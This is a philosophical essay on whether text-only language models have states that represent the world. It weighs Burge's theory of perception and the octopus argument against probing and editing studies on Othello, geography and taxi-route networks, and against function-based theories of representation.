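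These models are now very old, so the results don't tell us how much current models depend on wording, but they still illustrate how to interpret a failure. Human vision also fails, as when a hidden lamp makes coal look white, and we explain the illusion by a process that usually gets lightness right. BERT's errors on the overlap test have a simpler explanation that refers only to the words. By Burge's standard, this is a reason to say that in those cases BERT was registering features of the text rather than representing the situations the text described.

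### The octopus on the sea floor

Bender and Koller's best-known argument is about a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen the islands, so it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

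The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only send a compliment that B used to send in reply to similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it cannot connect the words to the things they refer to. They argue that text-only models are in the same position.

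The story makes most sense as an argument from underdetermination:

1. The octopus receives only the signals in the cable.
2. The signals are compatible with many ways of pairing words with things.
3. Nothing else available to the octopus favours one pairing over the others.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the words refer to.

"Left" and "right" illustrate the second step. In a mirror image of our entire world, people would use "left" for what we call right, but they would send exactly the same messages as we do, including the ones about which hand most people write with. More messages would not help the octopus find out which world it was in, and Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument.

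However, the first two steps are also true of the eye, yet Burge holds that we perceive the world. The visual system works by principles that suit the environment in which it evolved, and according to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks science can favour some candidates for what an animal perceives because they matter to its eating, mating or escaping. So the argument depends on the third step. Training is a text-only model's counterpart to evolution. Bender and Koller need to show that training could never favour cups over patterns in the use of the word "cup" as what the model represents, and they can't show this from underdetermination alone.

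### Replies to the octopus

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects to the definition behind the octopus story, pointing out that if understanding means connecting forms with communicative intents, a system that handles only forms fails by definition. The objection is fair if the story is meant to prove that such systems cannot understand. Bender and Koller could answer that the definition is reasonable, but then the story only illustrates it.

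Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, for help with the bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The blogger Gwern Branwen later got reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, although he had to work on the wording of his request. *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that such successes miss the point, because Bender and Koller meant the scenarios to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to test it. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their reason was that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This would be true of a system that stored its replies, but one that learned to compute them could answer new messages, just as someone who has learned to add does not need to memorise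 every sum.

Bender and Koller also present a narrower case, in which a model trains on English text and is given many photographs, with nothing to link the two. The model would have no way to answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) argues that this case is misleading. It compares the vectors of language models with those of computer vision models and concludes that some ability to refer to things emerges from text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that researchers can map word vectors from language models onto those from visual models precisely enough to find the right visual concept from the text.

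These results weaken the second step of the argument. If the relations among words resemble the relations among images, many pairings of words with things no longer fit. But a text-only model has no images, and researchers are the ones comparing it with a model that does. The comparison shows that someone could connect the words to pictures, as one can match a map to a coastline by its shape. It leaves open whether the model itself uses the resemblance in a way that makes its states about dogs.

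*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes a broader objection, that arguments like this one inevitably lead to dualism, which it considers defeatist for an applied field. This seems too quick, because someone can ask how the word "coconut" in a network is connected to coconuts without believing in anything beyond causes and physical things.

### What salmon smell

Burge's account of salmon is a precedent for a system that tracks something distant without perceiving it. A salmon can travel thousands of miles back to the stream where it hatched, relying mostly on smell for long stretches. Burge, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, grants that its sense of smell shows "a kind of mimicking of direction constancy". He denies that this is actual direction constancy, because biologists can explain the fish's behavior by what it registers, without mentioning accuracy.

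Burge says one reliable sign of perception is the ability to determine both the direction and the distance of a source without serial sampling. Serial sampling is taking one reading after another and comparing them, as someone might find a gas leak by walking around a house and sniffing. As far as anyone knows, no single state of the salmon's sense of smell gives both the direction and the distance of anything. Burge also has a more general doubt about smell, because the chemical blends carried by air and water are changeable and have no definite shape.

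The reviewer thinks this generalises too quickly from vision. Salmon pick out a particular odour from a constantly changing mixture, remember it for years and treat it as a sign of their home stream. Many populations stop for long periods on the way home even though the smell is there throughout, so their migration is not a simple response to a stimulus. On this view, a system that fails to show the constancies familiar from vision could still have others.

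Carvalho (2014), in *Olfactory Objects*, develops this reply for smell in general. He argues that we need to distinguish what the nose registers from what smell represents, whereas he reads Burge as saying that we gain nothing from the distinction. His reason is that most odours are complex mixtures that arrive with many irrelevant chemicals. The olfactory system has to extract one blend from this background and treat it as the same odour while the chemicals at the nose vary. Millar (2019), in *Smelling Objects*, also argues that smell has constancies, and that it separates figure from background without depending on space.

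If we apply Burge's sign to text, a text-only model does worse than the salmon. It can take in a whole sentence without moving around to sample it, but the sentence gives the cup's position relative to the plate, not its direction and distance from the model. The salmon at least has a location relative to its stream. A model that responded the same way to all the descriptions of Ana's table might also only be mimicking a constancy, if patterns in word use explained everything it did.

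The critics' view gives the model a better chance. If a constancy need not be spatial, the model's lack of a location does not count against it, and extracting one arrangement from descriptions in English and French and from different points of view looks much like extracting one odour from a changing mixture. But if Carvalho is right, smell represents the odour in the air, not its usual source. He points out that someone who smells rose oil from a bottle is under no illusion, even if there are no roses nearby.

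Similarly, if Ana's sentence appeared in a novel, a reader who thought the cup in the story was left of the plate would be right, even though no such cup existed. So even if a model had a constancy for text, its states might be accurate or inaccurate only about what the text describes, which need not exist. For a state to be about the cup on Ana's table, something would have to connect the state to that table as well as to her sentence.

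## What internal models of the world have been found in text-only systems?

We need to know whether models have states that carry information about how a table is arranged before we can ask what would connect such a state to Ana's table. Researchers have looked for these states by reading, and sometimes editing, the activations of networks that receive only tokens.

People often confuse three results of this work. Suppose a network has processed "The cup is left of the plate". If a probe can read the cup's position from the activations, the position is decodable. If someone edits the activations until the probe reads "right", and the network continues the text as though the cup were on the right, the network uses the position. If it also handles unfamiliar tasks that depend on the arrangement, such as describing the table after someone turns it round, it generalises as if it had the correct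 structure.

A model may not use the information that researchers can decode from its internal states. The wear on a car's tyres, for example, carries information about how far the car has gone, but nothing in the car uses it. Even a model that does use the information may not generalise to new cases, just as a child can use a times table up to twelve without being able to multiply thirteen by seventeen.

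### A network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record is a list of squares such as F4, and each of the 60 playable squares has its own token. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board, or any information that C4 is next to B4.

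The main training set held 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This network still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

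They then tested whether the network's activations encoded the state of the board. They recorded the activations after each move, paired them with the true state of every square (black, white or empty), trained probes on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer of processing, misclassified 1.7% at the best layer.

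However, a powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. As a control, the same kind of probe was trained on a network with random weights, which also preserves some traces of the moves. That probe got at least 25% of squares wrong, so the trained network must have computed much of the board from the moves.

To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it:

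1. They gave the network part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. They chose one square, for example a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read black there.
3. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier information that still fits the old board.
4. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

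Suppose a line of squares holds a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, the move no longer traps anything on that line, so it is illegal unless it traps a disc on another line. The tokens haven't changed, so a network that didn't use its internal board would keep predicting the same moves.

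If the edited board had ten legal moves, Li and colleagues compared them with the network's ten most probable moves and counted each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case after the edit, while its original predictions, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced boards that no legal game can reach, so they were not in the network's training data. The average still fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

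*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probe had failed because it used the wrong labels. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75% with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher's labels divide up the variable differently from the network's representation.

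The linear reading also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding a vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activation, v is the direction that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and α sets the strength of the edit. When they flipped discs this way, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found that towards the end of a game, the network often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Editing the board still changed the moves in these positions, so the network seems to have used both its representation of the board and some shortcuts.

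Othello is a weak test of contact with a physical world, because the rules and the list of moves determine the colour of every disc. Li and colleagues point out that a program that computes the board from the moves is easy to write. The network's input therefore had none of the underdetermination that affects vision and sentences like Ana's. The computer-generated games also had no physical board for the network to track.

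### Colours, directions and places

Ordinary text does not determine the things it is about. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether similarities between colour words in a language model match similarities between colours in human vision. They used a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. For each pair of the 18 most common colour terms, they measured how similar the words were in the model and how similar the colours were in that space. They then ranked the pairs by each measure and compared the rankings.

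BERT's best layer scored 0.26 for words taken from ordinary sentences, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. Much simpler methods came close to BERT's score. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and a count of which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17. In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the colours and subtracted the score it got on shuffled colours. BERT reached 0.76 and fastText 0.72. Much of the structure of colour can therefore be recovered from which words people use together. The comparison also covers only decoding, since no one edited the colour vectors to see whether the output changed.

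Patel and Pavlick tested models' grasp of directions and colours through their written answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick built small grids out of text characters, in which the position of a special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". They also asked models for the numerical codes that computers use for colours, after the models had seen related colours paired with their codes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, credit this work with showing that larger models can match direction words to places in a grid and do the same in other layouts. This is evidence of generalisation, but the examples had already tied some words to positions, so the models only had to extend the pattern.

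In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. In the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places the probe had not seen. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures and 89% in the release dates of songs, films and books.

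A probe can score well even if the model doesn't contain a map. If the model only stores which country each place is in, the probe could learn to output roughly 46 degrees north for anything in France. This would put Lille too far south and Marseille too far north, but the probe would still score well across the whole world. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country.

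Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions lay closer to the correct spot than the prediction for the place itself. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left a country out of the probe's training data, still far better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right absolute position. They call this weak evidence, since the model could still be combining labels for regions that cross national borders.

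They also warn that decoding information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it, and they ran some small interventions on the 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", and set a single unit that tracked release dates to different values, which changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off one unit that tracked location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The experiment with dates is good evidence that the model uses the information on a narrow task. The Etna experiment is weaker evidence of a map, because a unit that stored only the continent would give the same result. A more direct test would be to move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about distances changed to match.

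### Good predictions from a bad map?

Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that predicting legal moves can be a poor test of whether a system has the right structure. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, where players take turns until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random and kept no record of the board would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

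Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The real street plan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with some random variation, and random walks. All three networks predicted a legal turn almost every time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

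Vafa and colleagues then tested longer continuations. In the compression test, two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should have allowed the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes led to different situations, and the network should have treated them differently. These tests resemble the requirements for constancy across different wordings of Ana's sentence, but they examine the network's outputs rather than its internal states.

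The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1 for compression, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they added errors at the same rate to real routes, and the map drawn from those was much closer to Manhattan's real street plan.

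Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined this case in *World Modeling in Transformers* by looking inside the network trained on random walks. They argue that the network had an excellent internal map but could still take a wrong turn when it misrepresented its current location on that map.

They first found a direction in the activations for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, these directions identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. When the network had brought the taxi to an intersection next to the destination, they "teleported" it by editing the activations to represent an intersection on another side of the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when they used the direction for a random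 intersection. The network also had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. Without the compass, its turns stayed legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the network packing thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so that their directions overlap. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the true position fades, and the signal for a wrong one can dominate. The researchers could read the correct shared intersection for all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed it. When they strengthened the signal for the true position during the test, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

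This makes it hard to argue that the random-walk network had no coherent map, though a score of 0.69 means it still failed often. The other two networks did much worse. The table combines results from both teams. For the detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced an average of one turn in ten with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours | Intersections readable at 90% accuracy |
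|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with variation | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent. Human writing is purposeful, more like a championship game or a direct route than a random walk, so ordinary language models may not resemble the networks trained on random data.

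Coordinates were also readable in the random-walk network. A linear readout of its intersection directions accounted for 98.8% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the network used the identity of the intersection and the direction of the destination, but they note that they did not show it using the coordinates.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on this test, called compression. The best score, 0.53, came from a version of Qwen 1.5. These models are two or more generations old. A low score shows that a model's judgements depended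 on how the puzzle described the seats, but given the reanalysis of the taxi network, it doesn't show that the model lacks an internal state for the arrangement.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied generalisation in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a new task. If a network has learned the structure behind its data, it should need only a few examples to learn other tasks that depend on that structure.

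They trained a network on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in later positions. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the mass of the planet, m₂ is the mass of the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law every time.

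This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. Dividing the force by the planet's mass, m₁, gives the planet's acceleration, G × m₂ / r², which doesn't depend on m₁. A planet's orbit therefore contains almost no information about its own mass, and without that mass no one could work out the size of the force from positions alone. But the unknown mass doesn't explain all of the network's errors, because the sun's pull on a planet weakens with distance whatever the planet weighs, and three of the five formulas don't include distance at all.

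The same study tested Othello networks by assigning each board a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network on a small sample of these labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that end in the same position. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on Othello, no better than an untrained one. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. When trained to output the whole board, the networks often produced one that had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

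Li and Nanda had found that the board could be read from a network and that the network used it to predict moves. These later results show that a network can use the board this way without relying on it for a new task. Beckmann and colleagues add that a network can group positions by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. Their taxi network represented intersections with the same legal turns by similar internal directions, so many of its mistakes about position were harmless.

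### Comparisons with human concepts

Other researchers have compared what models and people associate with words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that language alone was enough for a model to approximate human knowledge in some domains, such as emotion, but left a noticeable gap in sensorimotor domains, which concern what we sense and how we move. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models agreed closely with human ratings of words on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and less closely on those that do.

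*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models, including frontier ones, on abstract words by repeating two experiments in which psychologists had asked people to list the properties of a concept. For abstract nouns, people list many sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers consistently differed from theirs by a large margin. However, the researchers did find features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so the information was present to some degree, although the models did not use it as people do.

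These tests measure agreement with people rather than accuracy about the world. They also can't isolate the effect of lacking senses in many frontier models, because developers now train those models on images as well as text.

### Do text and image networks converge?

If the structure in text comes from the world, a network trained on text and one trained on images might develop similar internal representations. In a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) suggested that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that their measure compares which items each network places close together. For example, if an image network places two beach photographs near each other, a language model should do the same with their captions.

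*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that more capable language models still align better with vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But text and image networks matched each other much less closely than networks of the same kind did.

The choice of text may also matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained a network with 109 million parameters only on the text that accompanied 940 million web images. The network learned by predicting its own internal vectors rather than the next token. It scored 0.184 for alignment with vision, while Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only language model over 600 times larger, scored 0.154. Text that people write to accompany images may carry more of the structure of what is visible, but the different training method could also explain the result.

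Critics question whether the measures show convergence on reality. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend when they used CKA, another common measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports Gröger and colleagues' argument that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more common as networks grow. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other and found a CKA similarity of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 between networks with random weights. That result does not directly test alignment between text and images, but it shows that two networks can score highly without having learned anything.

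An intervention avoids some of these problems because it tests what a vector does, not just which other vectors lie near it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looked for the direction in each network's activations that most increases the network's tendency to produce a given word or assign an image to a given class. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of an image. The vision-language model named a different object, but only in the region of the image where they had added the direction.

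This is the best evidence so far that structure learned from text can serve the same function in a network that processes images. However, a vision-language model is trained to describe images in words, so its image states must already be in a form it can use to produce words. The researchers also had to fit the rotation themselves, using words whose directions they knew in both networks, while the text-only model has access only to its own directions.

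## When does an internal structure represent the world and not just the text?

BERT's vectors for colour words partly match the similarities between colours, but so do simple counts of which words appear near each other. Tracking how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" helps a network predict text. If that usage mirrors the similarities between colours, any structure that matches the usage will also match those similarities, whether or not matching them helps the network predict text.

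Suppose a shopkeeper uses a chart of her umbrella sales to decide how many to order. The chart also matches the rainfall, because people buy umbrellas when it rains. Her orders work out well because the chart matches sales, not rainfall. If umbrellas became fashionable in dry weather, the chart would stop matching the rainfall, but she would still order the right number. Williams raises the same possibility for text-only models. Their internal structures may be useful only because they match the statistics of language, and their resemblance to the world may be a side effect.

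### Correspondence is cheap

A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states match relations among external things. Such mappings are easy to find. Three network states with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to three towns ordered from south to north, and also to three siblings ordered from youngest to oldest. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, so correspondence alone can't be enough for representation.

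Most philosophers who explain representation by correspondence therefore add that the system must use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that each respond mainly when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain can activate this network while the rat stays still, and so find the shortest route to a goal. If the connections matched the layout less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

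Williams divides exploitation into two requirements:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing has to respond to the internal relations that make up the structure. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Williams draws on, gives an example that fails this test. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades.
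- **Success relevance.** The system's success at its tasks has to depend on how well the structure matches the external things. The frog's brain might well respond to distances between its own patterns of activity, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help it catch flies.

Experiments that edit a network's activations, such as those on Othello, are relevant mainly to the first requirement. Even for that requirement, Williams requires more than showing that one activation has an effect, because a structure consists of relations between activations.

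### Getting from Poland to Warsaw

His main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They gave language models an example question and answer about the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the processing, the model's internal state would have produced the answer "Poland". At certain layers the network then added a particular vector to this state, which changed the answer to "Warsaw". If we call that vector *c*,

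state for "Poland" + *c* → "Warsaw"

The researchers extracted *c* and added it to the model's state while it processed other prompts. The model then produced "Beijing" where it would have produced "China", and "Mogadishu" where it would have produced "Somalia". So the same vector had roughly the same effect for different countries.

Adding the vector often left the answer unchanged, although the right city moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 37% of cases, it had no effect. Failures were less common for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. The result therefore shows that the models sometimes use this mechanism, but not that they have a general procedure for finding capitals.

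This result also falls short of what Williams needs, because it shows that adding *c* changes the output, but not that the network compares one internal state with another. He suggests, and calls it speculative, that the network might compute the step from its state for "France" to its state for "Paris", and then take the same step from "Poland". If it did, its processing would be sensitive to a relation between states. Success relevance would still be an open question, because the step could correspond either to the relation between a country and its capital or to a pattern in how people use the two words.

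### What if Poland moved its capital?

Whether a correspondence explains success depends on what counts as success. When a model answers "Warsaw", we could describe it as stating the capital of Poland or as predicting the most likely next token. At present, the answer succeeds under both descriptions.

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first, so most still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". No one retrains the model. Its answer "Warsaw" is still a success if its task is to predict what people write, but is now a failure if its task is to state the capital. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we could not tell from its activations which description of the task is right.

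To choose between them, Williams looks at the model's history. A frog snaps its tongue at small black things that fly past. The habit lasted because those things were usually food, not because they were small and black. On Shea's account, this makes catching food the frog's task, so a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed. Similarly, we can ask which feature of a model's answers caused training to preserve the habit of producing them.

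### What each kind of training keeps

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The algorithm cannot detect when the most likely continuation of a passage is false. Williams therefore concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text.

Williams reaches a different conclusion about tuning on human preferences. People compare the model's answers, often with instructions to favour honest and helpful ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Williams argues that this training selects against false answers because they are false, so a model tuned in this way can have the task of saying what is true.

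Developers also reward models for answers that pass an automated check, for instance when the final answer matches a stored one. Williams doesn't discuss this method, but he extends his conclusion to processes similar to preference tuning. His reasoning seems to apply if someone chose the stored answers because they were true.

The Warsaw example shows how much these conclusions depend on people. Suppose training continued after the capital had moved:

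| Kind of training | What makes an answer more probable | How long training would favour "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The next token in the text | While most new text still says "Warsaw" |
| Human preferences | A score based on raters' choices | While raters think Warsaw is the capital |
| Checked answers | A match with the stored answer | Until someone updates the stored answer |

None of these methods compares the model's answer with Poland itself. Williams argues that the pre-training algorithm responds to probable words, which only tend to be true. One could make the same objection to preference tuning, which responds to approval, because approved answers also only tend to be true.

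He could reply that the frog's tongue doesn't test for nutrition either, and that what matters is why the habit persisted. Raters usually approve of "Warsaw" because it is the capital. But the same fact explains why so many people wrote "Warsaw" in the training text. Still, a rater judges the model's own answer and can reject it for being false, whereas the writers of the training text were not responding to the model. Preference tuning is therefore better evidence of a task that involves truth, but only on subjects the raters know about.

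### Comparing the world with the word statistics

We can know a model's task without knowing which correspondence it exploits. A model whose task is to predict text might still use a structure that matches the real capitals. Suppose it has to continue a passage in the voice of someone who is bad at geography. It could start from the correct capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth, or it could go straight from patterns among words to a likely continuation.

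Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities, using cases where the two structures differ. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a layer of the network so that its arrangement of countries and cities matched the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust the original layer to match the word statistics more closely. Whichever change improved the model's performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits. Better performance would mean more accurate text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and more true answers for a model tuned on human preferences.

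An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to half of this. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They moved the activations for a city closer to its real coordinates or further away, and asked the models which country it was in. The answers got much worse when the activations were moved away and slightly better when they were moved closer, so they depended on how well the activations matched the cities' real locations.

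Williams points out that neither model was tuned on human preferences, so by his reasoning Chen and colleagues should have scored how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also did not compare the effect with that of changing the internal map's match with word statistics, so the map might matter only because it resembles patterns in how people mention cities and countries.

The comparison will be hard to make well. Sydney may appear near "Australia" more often than Canberra does, but after the words "the capital of Australia is", most writers probably put "Canberra". Statistics that include this much context will nearly always match the facts. The two structures then differ only where writers are mostly wrong or out of date, as in the Warsaw example, and researchers could learn the most from those cases.

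### States with the function of tracking the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in its final form in February 2026, reaches a more confident conclusion than Williams. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue there that text-only models can have states that are about the world, whatever people read into them. They set two conditions:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
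2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

The second condition gives the state a function, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. It also makes error possible. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, a state that training had selected for carrying information about the capital would be wrong, even if everyone still approved of its effects.

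On this account, language models meet the first condition because people's dealings with the world shape their writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the models depend on people for all of these links to the world, whereas animals do not. Their main argument for the second condition concerns training after pre-training. If judges compare pairs of answers purely on truthfulness, and an algorithm makes the better answer in each pair more probable, then the internal states that survive do so because they carry information that helps the model give true answers.

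Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text could sometimes be enough. This is most plausible where strict rules generate the data, as in a board game, because keeping track of the board is a good way to predict legal moves. The Othello networks support this, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary writing.

Grindrod objects that pre-training supplies most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training determined whether its states are about the world. The reply is that having states about the world doesn't depend on having impressive abilities, since some simple animals have states that represent, and a system could write excellent prose without any. This seems right, but a theory that requires a history of selection has a strange consequence. Suppose someone filled a network with random weights that happened to be identical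 to those of a fully trained model. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but on such a theory only the trained one would represent anything.

The theory may also count too many systems as representing the world. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary of the argument, asked how it distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a device that holds something such as an oven's temperature near a target. Engineers also adjust these controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Function theorists could accept that the controller represents temperature in a very simple way. They stress that representational states don't require a mind or any understanding of language. But Burge denies that a thermostat represents temperature, so function theorists who gave this answer would be setting a lower threshold for representation than he does.

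### Would this satisfy Burge?

Burge describes a predator detector whose false alarms give an animal useful exercise. The example is a problem for any theory that treats error as a failure of function. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as finding a "root mismatch" between the two ideas. On his view, evolution favours the detector because of what the animal does when it goes off, not because of the detection itself. A perception can also be accurate without serving any function, as when an animal correctly sees the shape of a hill that makes no difference to its life. Burge accepts that evolution produced perception and that an animal's needs help determine what it perceives, and denies only that this makes accuracy the same as success in serving a function.

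A similar mismatch can arise in training. If a rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model would lose reward for having an internal state that correctly tracked Canberra as the capital.

Function theorists can reply that Burge has chosen the wrong function. They can say the detector's function is to carry information about predators, so it fails whenever it goes off with no predator present, even if the animal comes to no harm. A missed predator may be fatal while a false alarm does little harm, so selection can favour a detector whose alarms are usually false. If they are right, function theorists can separate error from harm without giving up their theory.

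The reply works as long as the exercise is a side benefit. But if false alarms kept animals fit for thousands of generations, and this was the main reason the detector survived, the function theorist would have to say that the detector is partly for making the animal run. It would then be unclear why an alarm on a safe day counts as an error. Burge can call it a false alarm whatever the detector's history. The function theorist would face the same problem with a model if raters consistently rewarded a popular mistake.

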